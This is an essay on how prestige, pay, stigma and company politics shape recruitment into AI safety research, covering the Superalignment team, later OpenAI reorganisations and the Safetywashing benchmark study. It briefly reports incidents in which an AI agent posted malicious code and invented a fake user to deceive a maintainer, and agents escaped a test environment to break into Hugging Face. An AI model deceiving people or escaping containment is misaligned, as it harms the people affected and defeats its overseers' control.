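That same month Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had recently attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades as "not grounded on science". In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. This is a good argument for caution if the estimate is roughly right, but neither the argument nor Hinton's Nobel Prize answers Huang's complaint about where the number came from.

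Hinton has also shared his audience with alignment researchers. In November 2026 he appeared on stage at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with Paul Christiano, who had funded the small forum prize in 2017. Christiano told the crowd that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The alignment researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans gave the lectures in earlier years.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called both men AI pioneers, and the sock puppets and the three-year warning in the headline both came from Christiano's remarks. Merton would have expected the laureate to get most of the credit. This was only one article in Forbes Australia, but a $5,000 contest probably could not have brought an alignment researcher that kind of attention.

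### The third laureate

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, but he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he attributes recent attacks by AI agents on real computer systems to badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He considers such incidents "totally preventable". 박 (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

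LeCun's explanation covers only half of what went wrong in Christiano's example in Toronto. During an evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It then invented a second user to help persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. A better sandbox would have kept the agent off GitHub but would not have made it any less willing to deceive people.

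His comparison with jets also implies that safety researchers have plenty to do, since aircraft became safe through decades of work by engineers and regulators. But he doesn't think AI safety work needs to start from the fear that AI will seize power.

The three laureates disagree about the risk of extinction, so their influence on an ambitious student partly cancels out. The award shows that all three are brilliant at deep learning, but the student can't tell from it which of them is right about the risk. LeCun also attaches some stigma to the safety community. He calls effective altruism, which has funded much of the field, "super toxic" and says its adherents in AI companies suffer from paranoia. Someone who hopes to work for him might hesitate to list a safety fellowship on a CV.

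### Did researchers change their minds?

The share of papers on safety at the main conferences rose most between 2023 and 2024, just after Hinton and Bengio spoke out. But ChatGPT had come out about six months before Hinton left Google, and Bengio says it made him change course. If ChatGPT alarmed both men and also gave thousands of other researchers something new to study, the share would have risen after their endorsements even if the endorsements had no effect. New funding for safety arrived in the same period and may also have contributed.

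Surveys of researchers are more direct evidence. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and compared the answers with those from earlier rounds of their survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate 2019 survey with a similar question.

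| Year | Respondents | Want safety to have more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2019 (separate survey) | up to 524 | 68% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

Nearly all of the rise came before 2022, when Hinton was still at Google and ChatGPT did not exist. Definitions of safety research differed between the surveys, which may explain some of the jump between 2016 and 2019, but not the lack of change afterwards. Given the sample sizes, the change between 2022 and 2023 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a large effect of the endorsements on this question would have shown up, but a small one could have been missed.

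On another question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023.

The survey answers most relevant to recruitment are about the problem of an advanced AI giving you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, and most thought it was harder than other problems, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Researchers can therefore respect alignment, and even sign a statement about it, without choosing to work on it.

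Critics object to how Katja Grace and colleagues framed their survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports suspicions that the organisers' funding from effective altruists influenced the survey's questions about extinction. Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about that risk.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) included a more open question in their survey: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they used 4,260 completed responses.

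Only 3.4 percent named existential risk and 4.0 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, and 5.1 percent were most worried about hype. At most 12 percent named anything close to alignment, even counting answers about advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and the loss of human agency.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. Grace and colleagues also found more concern about false information than about AI systems with the wrong goals. But the answers to the open question are probably a better guide to what researchers think about unprompted, and few think about alignment. About 4 percent of those invited are in the data, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The survey also ended before Hinton's Nobel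 Prize and two years before the agent incidents of 2026, which may well have changed some minds.

Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) was inevitable, 5 percent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of other researchers. A laureate might therefore achieve more by changing a colleague's forecast about AGI than by asking for sympathy.

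The public seems to have been easier to convince than students. In a July 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement, compared with about 40 percent of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

The endorsements may have had their clearest effect on funders. Few people without Bengio's reputation could have raised $200 million from two governments for a nonprofit that was 16 months old. That money can pay for a lot of safety jobs, which would attract people who have never read the statement. His influence may be strongest at Mila, the institute he founded, which was near the top of the list of organisations leading safety papers at the main conferences. Researchers could look for a Bengio effect by comparing its growth since 2023 with that of similar institutes, although students who already cared about safety may have chosen Mila because of him.

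### Honours for safety work itself

Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award, and Hinton also won a Nobel Prize, for making neural networks work. Both turned to AI safety once their reputations were secure, rather like the Fields medallists who took up unfamiliar subjects after winning their medals. A cynical student could conclude that the way to become well known for speaking about safety is to spend 30 years on capabilities first.

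Some honours reward safety directly. In 2022 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave its $1 million award for AI that benefits humanity to Cynthia Rudin, for work on models that people can understand. In 2025 it gave the award to Stuart Russell, partly for his leadership in creating the field of AI safety. AI researchers respect the association, but its award is far less famous than the Nobel Prize.

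The press has been quicker to treat safety researchers as important. TIME's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, published in 2023, included Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jan Leike, who then helped run alignment research at OpenAI. A magazine list reaches students and their parents, though a hiring committee will give it less weight than an ICML award. TIME's list also honours the executives who build AI systems, so it can raise the standing of both safety research and AI development.

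### Making capabilities work less admirable

In the model with two pools of credit, halving the capabilities pool helps safety as much as doubling the safety pool. A behavioural scientist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 wanted to shrink the first and grow the second. The scientist compared safety research to green energy and capabilities research to burning fossil fuels, which benefits the people who do it while everyone shares the danger. The scientist proposed recruiting capabilities researchers through individual conversations, supported by fellowships, retreats and good dinners, and creating a lasting gap in prestige between the two fields.

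The gap mattered because safety organisations could not outbid rich companies. Oil companies pay well but still aren't prestigious places to work, and perhaps AI companies could end up the same way. The comparison is weak, though, because solar power can replace coal by supplying the same electricity, whereas a paper on deception doesn't give customers what they wanted from a better model.

One commenter thought the plan was hopeless and possibly harmful. The commenter argued that money, status and enjoyment kept hundreds of thousands of people in the field doing their current work, and that some leading researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without being persuaded. An organised campaign to convert them might seem weird or unethical, and safety had too few mentors to absorb many converts.

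The commenter also doubted that drawing people away from capabilities research would slow that research much. Suppose each doubling of the people in a field adds the same amount of progress. If 30 of 1,000 researchers work on safety and another 30 join them from capabilities, safety effort doubles, while capabilities effort falls from 970 people to 940, less than a twentieth of a halving. Nearly all the benefit would then come from the safety work that the new researchers do.

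A supporter of the plan replied that fewer than 1,000 people in the world advance general capabilities. If only 20 of the 970 drive progress and ten of them switch to safety, capabilities effort halves, while safety gains just ten people. The case for targeting famous researchers therefore depends on how much progress comes from a few people, and the two sides disagreed about that.

The commenter did like the idea of preparing for moments when researchers would be more receptive, such as after an alarming accident or a high-profile endorsement. Hinton gave such an endorsement within a year.

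### Moral stigma

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted a much harsher sanction than a prestige gap. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he predicted a non-violent social, cultural, political and economic movement against advanced AI. A later comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, defends ostracism as the way social primates have enforced cooperation for millions of years.

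Miller says stigma has slowed the development of nuclear power and several academic fields, including his own. He argues that activists held back behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology and research on intelligence by deterring students, blocking government funding and keeping papers out of leading journals.

He offers this as an insider's judgement, not a measurement. Behaviour geneticists have since run studies with more than a million participants. Even if he is right, those fields depended on universities, grants and journals, so people inside those institutions could do them real damage. But the leading AI companies have their own money and computers and can publish on their own websites.

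Stigma can also become partisan. A reader of *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* pointed out that the post presented AI as a liberal project. Liberals with no opinion on AI might start to support it because conservatives hated it.

### What oil and tobacco companies pay

Stigma seems to make recruiting more expensive. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students to choose between writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society and for Camel cigarettes at the same salary. Nearly nine in ten chose the cancer society, and they wanted an average of about $24,000 more a year to switch. Students lose nothing by sounding principled in a survey, so the real premium is probably smaller.

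Data on actual salaries support the same conclusion. Novak and Bilinski, in *Social Stigma and Executive Compensation*, found that tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies paid their executives more than comparable companies did. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu found from Swedish records that workers in more environmentally sustainable sectors earned about 9 percent less than similar workers elsewhere.

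Oil companies have also had trouble attracting students. Enrolment in American petroleum engineering courses fell by roughly three quarters in the decade after 2014. But the price of oil collapsed in 2014, and students had abandoned the subject after an earlier crash in the 1980s, when far fewer people worried about the climate. World oil consumption still reached a record in 2024, so the industry found enough workers to meet demand despite any loss of prestige.

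A pay premium can cancel the effect of stigma. In the two-pools model, halving the credit for capabilities work raises the number of people in safety from 30 to about 58. If companies respond with extra pay that researchers value at 0.05 units of credit, the number falls back to 30. A 9 percent premium would be a nuisance for most employers, but AI companies already spend so much on computing that they might hardly notice it.

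### Who would leave

Stigma most affects people who care what others think of their morals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of the 1,000 people at an AI company worry a great deal about safety. If contempt from outside drives away half of them but only a tenth of the other 800, the company keeps 820 people, and the share who worry falls from 20 percent to about 12. The company can replace the 180 who left by offering higher pay, but the people who stay will raise fewer objections when it wants to release something dangerous.

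The people who leave might not go into safety either. A programmer who quits an AI company in disgust can work for a bank.

Stigma against anyone associated with building advanced AI would also affect safety researchers at AI companies. These researchers supervise many MATS fellows and study models that nobody outside the companies can examine, but students who saw them as collaborators in a crime would not ask them for references.

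Accusations may also make people defend themselves instead of listening. Bengio writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. Calling him evil would have given him one more reason to ignore the warnings. However, he changed his mind because of ChatGPT, not because people had treated him gently.

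In his open letter to AI company staff, he tries to persuade people to leave without treating them with contempt. He addresses the researchers he trained and those who "trained on my work", says he doesn't judge the ones who stay, and concedes that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. He then asks anyone who truly puts safety first to leave, and tells them that places like LawZero need them. This avoids some of the problems with stigma because it offers people a respectable alternative. But only staff who put safety first are likely to accept, so the companies would still keep the people who care least about safety.

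Hinton is less critical of at least one of the companies. Kennedy (2026) reports in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that he is pleased Anthropic warns people about its own technology. A young researcher deciding whether to accept a job on Anthropic's safety team could cite Hinton in favor and Bengio against.

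## The standing of safety teams inside AI companies

Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company has to compete for status again, this time with colleagues in other departments. Outsiders mostly see a safety team's papers, but inside the company its standing shows in how much computing power it gets, how many people it can hire, how much they earn, and how easily its leader can reach the chief executive. Its standing also shows in whether it may publish its results and whether it can delay a product.

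Computing power is probably the most telling of these signs. A manager can praise a safety team without giving anything up, but a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time. Permission to publish matters most to people who may want to leave, since another employer can't read an internal report.

Companies disclose little about any of this, and much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from people who left it unhappy.

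### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a safety team that seemed to have strong support within the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, made the team's work his main research focus and led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

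The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale. The team would first need ways to train such a system on tasks too hard for people to judge, using other AI systems to help mark the answers. It would then search the system automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and check that its methods caught them. This would require a great deal of computing power.

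OpenAI tried to recruit successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!" It described alignment as a machine-learning problem to which they could make enormous contributions. Ruthenis had proposed a similar appeal to ambition a year earlier. OpenAI had about seven people working on alignment at the start of 2023, and the Superalignment team had about 25 when it ended. Some of them had come from other teams at the company, so it is unclear how many had switched to alignment in response to the recruitment.

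The team could also give money to outsiders. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, committed $10 million for grants of $100,000 to $2 million to universities, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for one-year grants of $150,000, half of it for computing. By comparison, the AI Alignment Prize had paid out $60,000 in total.

That month the team published its best-known result. People will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers tested a version of this problem by having a small model, roughly as good as GPT-2, label training examples for the much larger GPT-4. On language tasks GPT-4 did far better than the small model, which showed that it had not simply copied the small model's mistakes. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers trained it to stay confident in its own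 answers where they differed from the labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment needs.

### What happened to the 20 percent

Six people familiar with OpenAI's safety team told Kahn that it never received the computing power it was promised (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). The team received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

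One of these people said the team never learned how the company meant to count the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year and the company's total then doubled annually (both figures are invented). The team's share of OpenAI's computing power would have been:

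| Year | Company total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

So even on the most generous reading, a promise that sounded like a fifth of the company's computing power could have meant a fortieth of it by the fourth year. A researcher considering a job offer would learn more from a promise of a specific number of chips per quarter.

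Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not reply to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about why. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. One said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

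Sutskever did no more work at OpenAI after Altman's return, and the team lost the standing it had through him. The sources said nobody else on the team had the political weight to argue for its share.

Sutskever formally left in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its members to other jobs. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They wanted to put more effort into testing the models OpenAI was building and less into theories about future ones. That view of research doesn't explain why the company hadn't delivered the chips, but it is reasonable, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team later argued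 for something similar.

Few people who left OpenAI could speak as freely as Leike did, because its exit agreements at the time let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he would fix it. Until then, silence from other departing researchers was very weak evidence that they had been content.

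### OpenAI's later teams

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that the company had only about 16 people left working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together in protest. He no longer worked there when he gave these figures, but he had known the people involved.

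OpenAI kept creating safety roles and then rearranging them. In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Despite its name, the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI broke the team up in early 2026, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". He had left by August.

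OpenAI had a separate department for technical safety work, Safety Systems. Johannes Heidecke joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst and was running the department three years later, so a safety career there could lead to a senior position. Heidecke left in July 2026, when OpenAI reorganised again. Stan reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

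It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the teams' standing. Safety researchers who share a boss with the people training the models should find it easier to get access to those models and change how the company trains them. But if a safety concern threatens a launch date, one manager can now settle the matter before the chief executive hears about it.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. In 2025 its head gave up the job to become an intern on a health-care team because he missed hands-on work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate senior researchers handle biological, cyber and other risks, but disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. OpenAI says these researchers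 all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

By then OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Senior people were leaving other parts of the company too, so the departures don't prove that safety staff were doing especially badly.

The clearest conflict came in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

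Two of the cases involved contact with outsiders. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit investigating the incident, and says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which the three wrote together, Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive, through access she had asked the IT department to remove, and reported it within minutes.

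OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But the researchers' complaint about unclear rules is worrying even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them. Safety researchers often have to talk to outside evaluators and rival companies, which capabilities researchers can usually avoid. If safety researchers can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they face a risk that their colleagues don't.

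Safety gained standing as a subject at OpenAI in 2026 as leaders gave it more attention, even though some of the people who worked on it lost standing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who holds Sutskever's former post of chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. They included METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member.

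### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, to lead a team working on much the same problems. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier. In 2016, two of them, Chris Olah and chief executive Dario Amodei, had helped write one of the most influential early papers on AI safety, so a safety researcher at Anthropic doesn't have to explain to the chief executive why the subject matters. At Google DeepMind, the co-founder Shane Legg was the executive sponsor of the team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

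That team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent the year before and by another 37 percent so far that year, which made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. If Kokotajlo's count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of its comparable staff during 2024, which gave ambitious researchers a clear reason to apply to the growing team instead.

Neither company seems to have promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, so they can't be compared with OpenAI on whether they kept such a promise. But Anthropic has built monitors based on its interpretability team's research, which gives that team a practical role that a purely academic group would lack.

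The person in charge of safety at these companies often has other interests to balance in decisions about releases. Jared Kaplan, who became responsible for Anthropic's safety policy in 2024, is also its chief science officer. The original 2023 policy barred the company from training a more capable system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. A written rule helps a junior researcher who thinks a launch should wait, because they can point to it instead of having to win the argument when the launch is being decided.

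Anthropic's supporters can still make a good case that it turned safety into a route to influence. People who cared about safety founded the company, run it and represent it to governments. Its reputation helps it recruit, which gives competitors a reason to treat their own safety researchers better. When OpenAI's team collapsed, Leike could move to Anthropic, which had a large computing budget, and OpenAI's managers must have known that others could follow him.

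The opposing case is that Anthropic has drawn safety-minded people into building the systems they fear. The company has long argued that it can't do the most useful safety research without leading models, but building and selling those models takes far more people than studying their safety. Transformer criticizes AI executives for warning of catastrophe, presenting themselves as the responsible ones, and concluding that they must build the dangerous technology before someone worse does.

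Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people join such a company because of its reputation for safety, 30 to do safety research and 70 to work on the product. If the 70 would otherwise have worked for OpenAI, the company has gained 30 safety researchers with little loss to the field. If 50 of the 70 would otherwise have done safety research at a nonprofit or a university, the field has lost 20 people overall, even if none of the 30 would have done safety research otherwise. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

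*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies, but warns that companies may care more about profit as the stakes rise. Anthropic was founded last, so it has had less time to drift from that motive. On balance, the case for influence looks strong for someone who will work on safety there, but much weaker for someone drawn by Anthropic's reputation for safety to a job making Claude faster.

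### What safety researchers earn

For a graduate student, the biggest pay gap is between universities and AI companies. The average stipend for a computer science PhD is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. People who take a safety job at one of these companies straight from a PhD probably get their largest raise so far.

The highest-paid capabilities researchers have earned more than any safety researcher is known to have received. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta, which was assembling a team to build superintelligence, had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive told employees that only a few senior people got terms like that. The New York Times then reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked on models that handle images and text.

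In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Meta's offer to Deitke averaged $62.5 million a year, more than 100 times that salary. The true gap is smaller, because much of Meta's offer was in stock and the 100-fold figure leaves out OpenAI's equity, which could be worth more than the salary. Even Anthropic's Residency pays at an annual rate of at most $500,000.

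Very few people received offers like Deitke's, and ordinary researchers may face no pay gap. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic sets pay by level and would not make exceptions to match Meta's offers. A safety researcher there presumably earns the same as a capabilities researcher at the same level. He also said that many of his staff had turned Meta down. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if it is true, prestige and a sense of purpose were worth a great deal of money to them.

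So pay probably doesn't stop a typical engineer from moving to a safety team at the same company. It is a much bigger obstacle for the few stars whom supporters of targeted recruitment most want to convert, and for anyone considering a university or a nonprofit.

### Permission to publish

A high salary doesn't help a researcher's reputation if nobody outside the company can read their work. DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the publication Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but that staying insulated would probably be harder now.

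A former OpenAI employee described the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments concerned appearances rather than whether the research was sound. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. If a researcher thinks a paper has a 50 percent chance of approval, the credit for publishing it has to be twice as large for it to be as worth starting as a paper that is sure to appear. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides.

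Both accounts come from former employees of one company, whom Transformer did not name, but the incentive they describe would be especially bad for safety. A safety researcher who discovers that a model behaves badly has found something the company would prefer not to publicize, and may have nothing else to show for the year, while a capabilities researcher whose paper is blocked can still point to the product.

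Google DeepMind faces similar pressures. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had begun delaying some "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Yet it let its interpretability team publish their doubts about sparse autoencoders, and it publishes more safety papers at the main conferences than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some secrecy is justified. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help people misuse it, and that some safety methods also make models more capable. Another reason they give for not publishing is that writing papers is a chore.

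### The safety research that companies have reason to do

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the approach that fitted it best.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
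| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of possibly misaligned systems | 0 |

They then asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on this test, and a company would want it even if nobody there worried about a catastrophe.

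Their study found that companies had done very little work on model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design, and probably wouldn't gain much more reason to pursue them. Control had no papers either, but they left it off this list, evidently because they expected companies to need it before long. That need has become fairly obvious since agents broke into Hugging Face.

The count misses unpublished work, and papers don't measure effort or status. Mechanistic interpretability also came second without doing much for products, so fashion and founders' tastes must have mattered too. But the study suggests that a safety team is most secure when its work helps the company sell something or avoid embarrassment. An ambitious researcher who wants to study how thousands of AI agents might interact badly could have more freedom at a university, even on a fifth of the pay.

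### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The timing helped because OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

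The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and smaller ones such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Korbak and colleagues count 394 from OpenAI, about 30 percent of that total, though most of OpenAI's thousands of employees didn't sign. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever, who now works at his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

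Signing the open letter was evidently respectable. OpenAI's chief scientist signed a plan for dangers that many prominent researchers had dismissed in 2015. The company also endorsed the idea. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement".

That approval also makes the letter a poor test of standing at work. When the boss has signed, a junior employee's signature doesn't show that they could safely disagree with the boss. A petition against the launch of a particular model would be much better evidence. Some of the signers weren't safety researchers, and the letter asked a government to make slowing down possible for every company at once, which someone can sincerely want while working as hard as ever to stay ahead. It didn't ask the signers' employers for chips, staff or a veto over releases.

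Korbak and colleagues say that Wang coined the term "pacing". More than a thousand of her peers publicly adopted it, which is the kind of credit researchers are supposed to want. OpenAI fired her a little over two months later.

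## Weak or relabelled work when safety brings prestige

By 2026 safety research could win someone a competitive fellowship, a government grant or an honourable mention at ICML, and it could help a company reassure regulators. Because of these rewards, some people will label weak work as safety research, and others will apply the label to good work that mainly makes models more capable. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capabilities progress as safety progress.

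If safetywashing is common, the rise in safety papers since 2023 partly reflects researchers relabelling their work. The best attempt to measure the problem looks at benchmarks, because researchers usually cite benchmark scores when they claim that a system has become safer.

### Comparing safety scores with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how much common safety benchmarks measure apart from a model's general ability. They began by giving each model a capabilities score. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and made a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If *B* is the rescaled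 table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model *i* is

Capabilities score*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*.

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, near the top, and a tiny model from the Qwen family scored −7.56.

The same models then took the safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues reversed some of the scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the models on two lists. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

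1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

For comparison, the capabilities tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high tracks general ability about as closely as one capabilities test tracks another. The team counted anything below 0.4 as low. They also checked each benchmark against the computing power used to train the models, where they could estimate that figure.

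| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Answering questions that fooled earlier models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Conversing well | 0.79 | 0.80 |
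| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
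| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capabilities closely, but tests on the same broad subject could correlate with capabilities in opposite directions. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. Among image classifiers, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on naturally confusing pictures and −0.42 with resistance to deliberately altered ones.

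Sometimes the choice of formula decides the result. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. It adds the squared gap between confidence *c* and accuracy *a* to a term that depends on accuracy alone:

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

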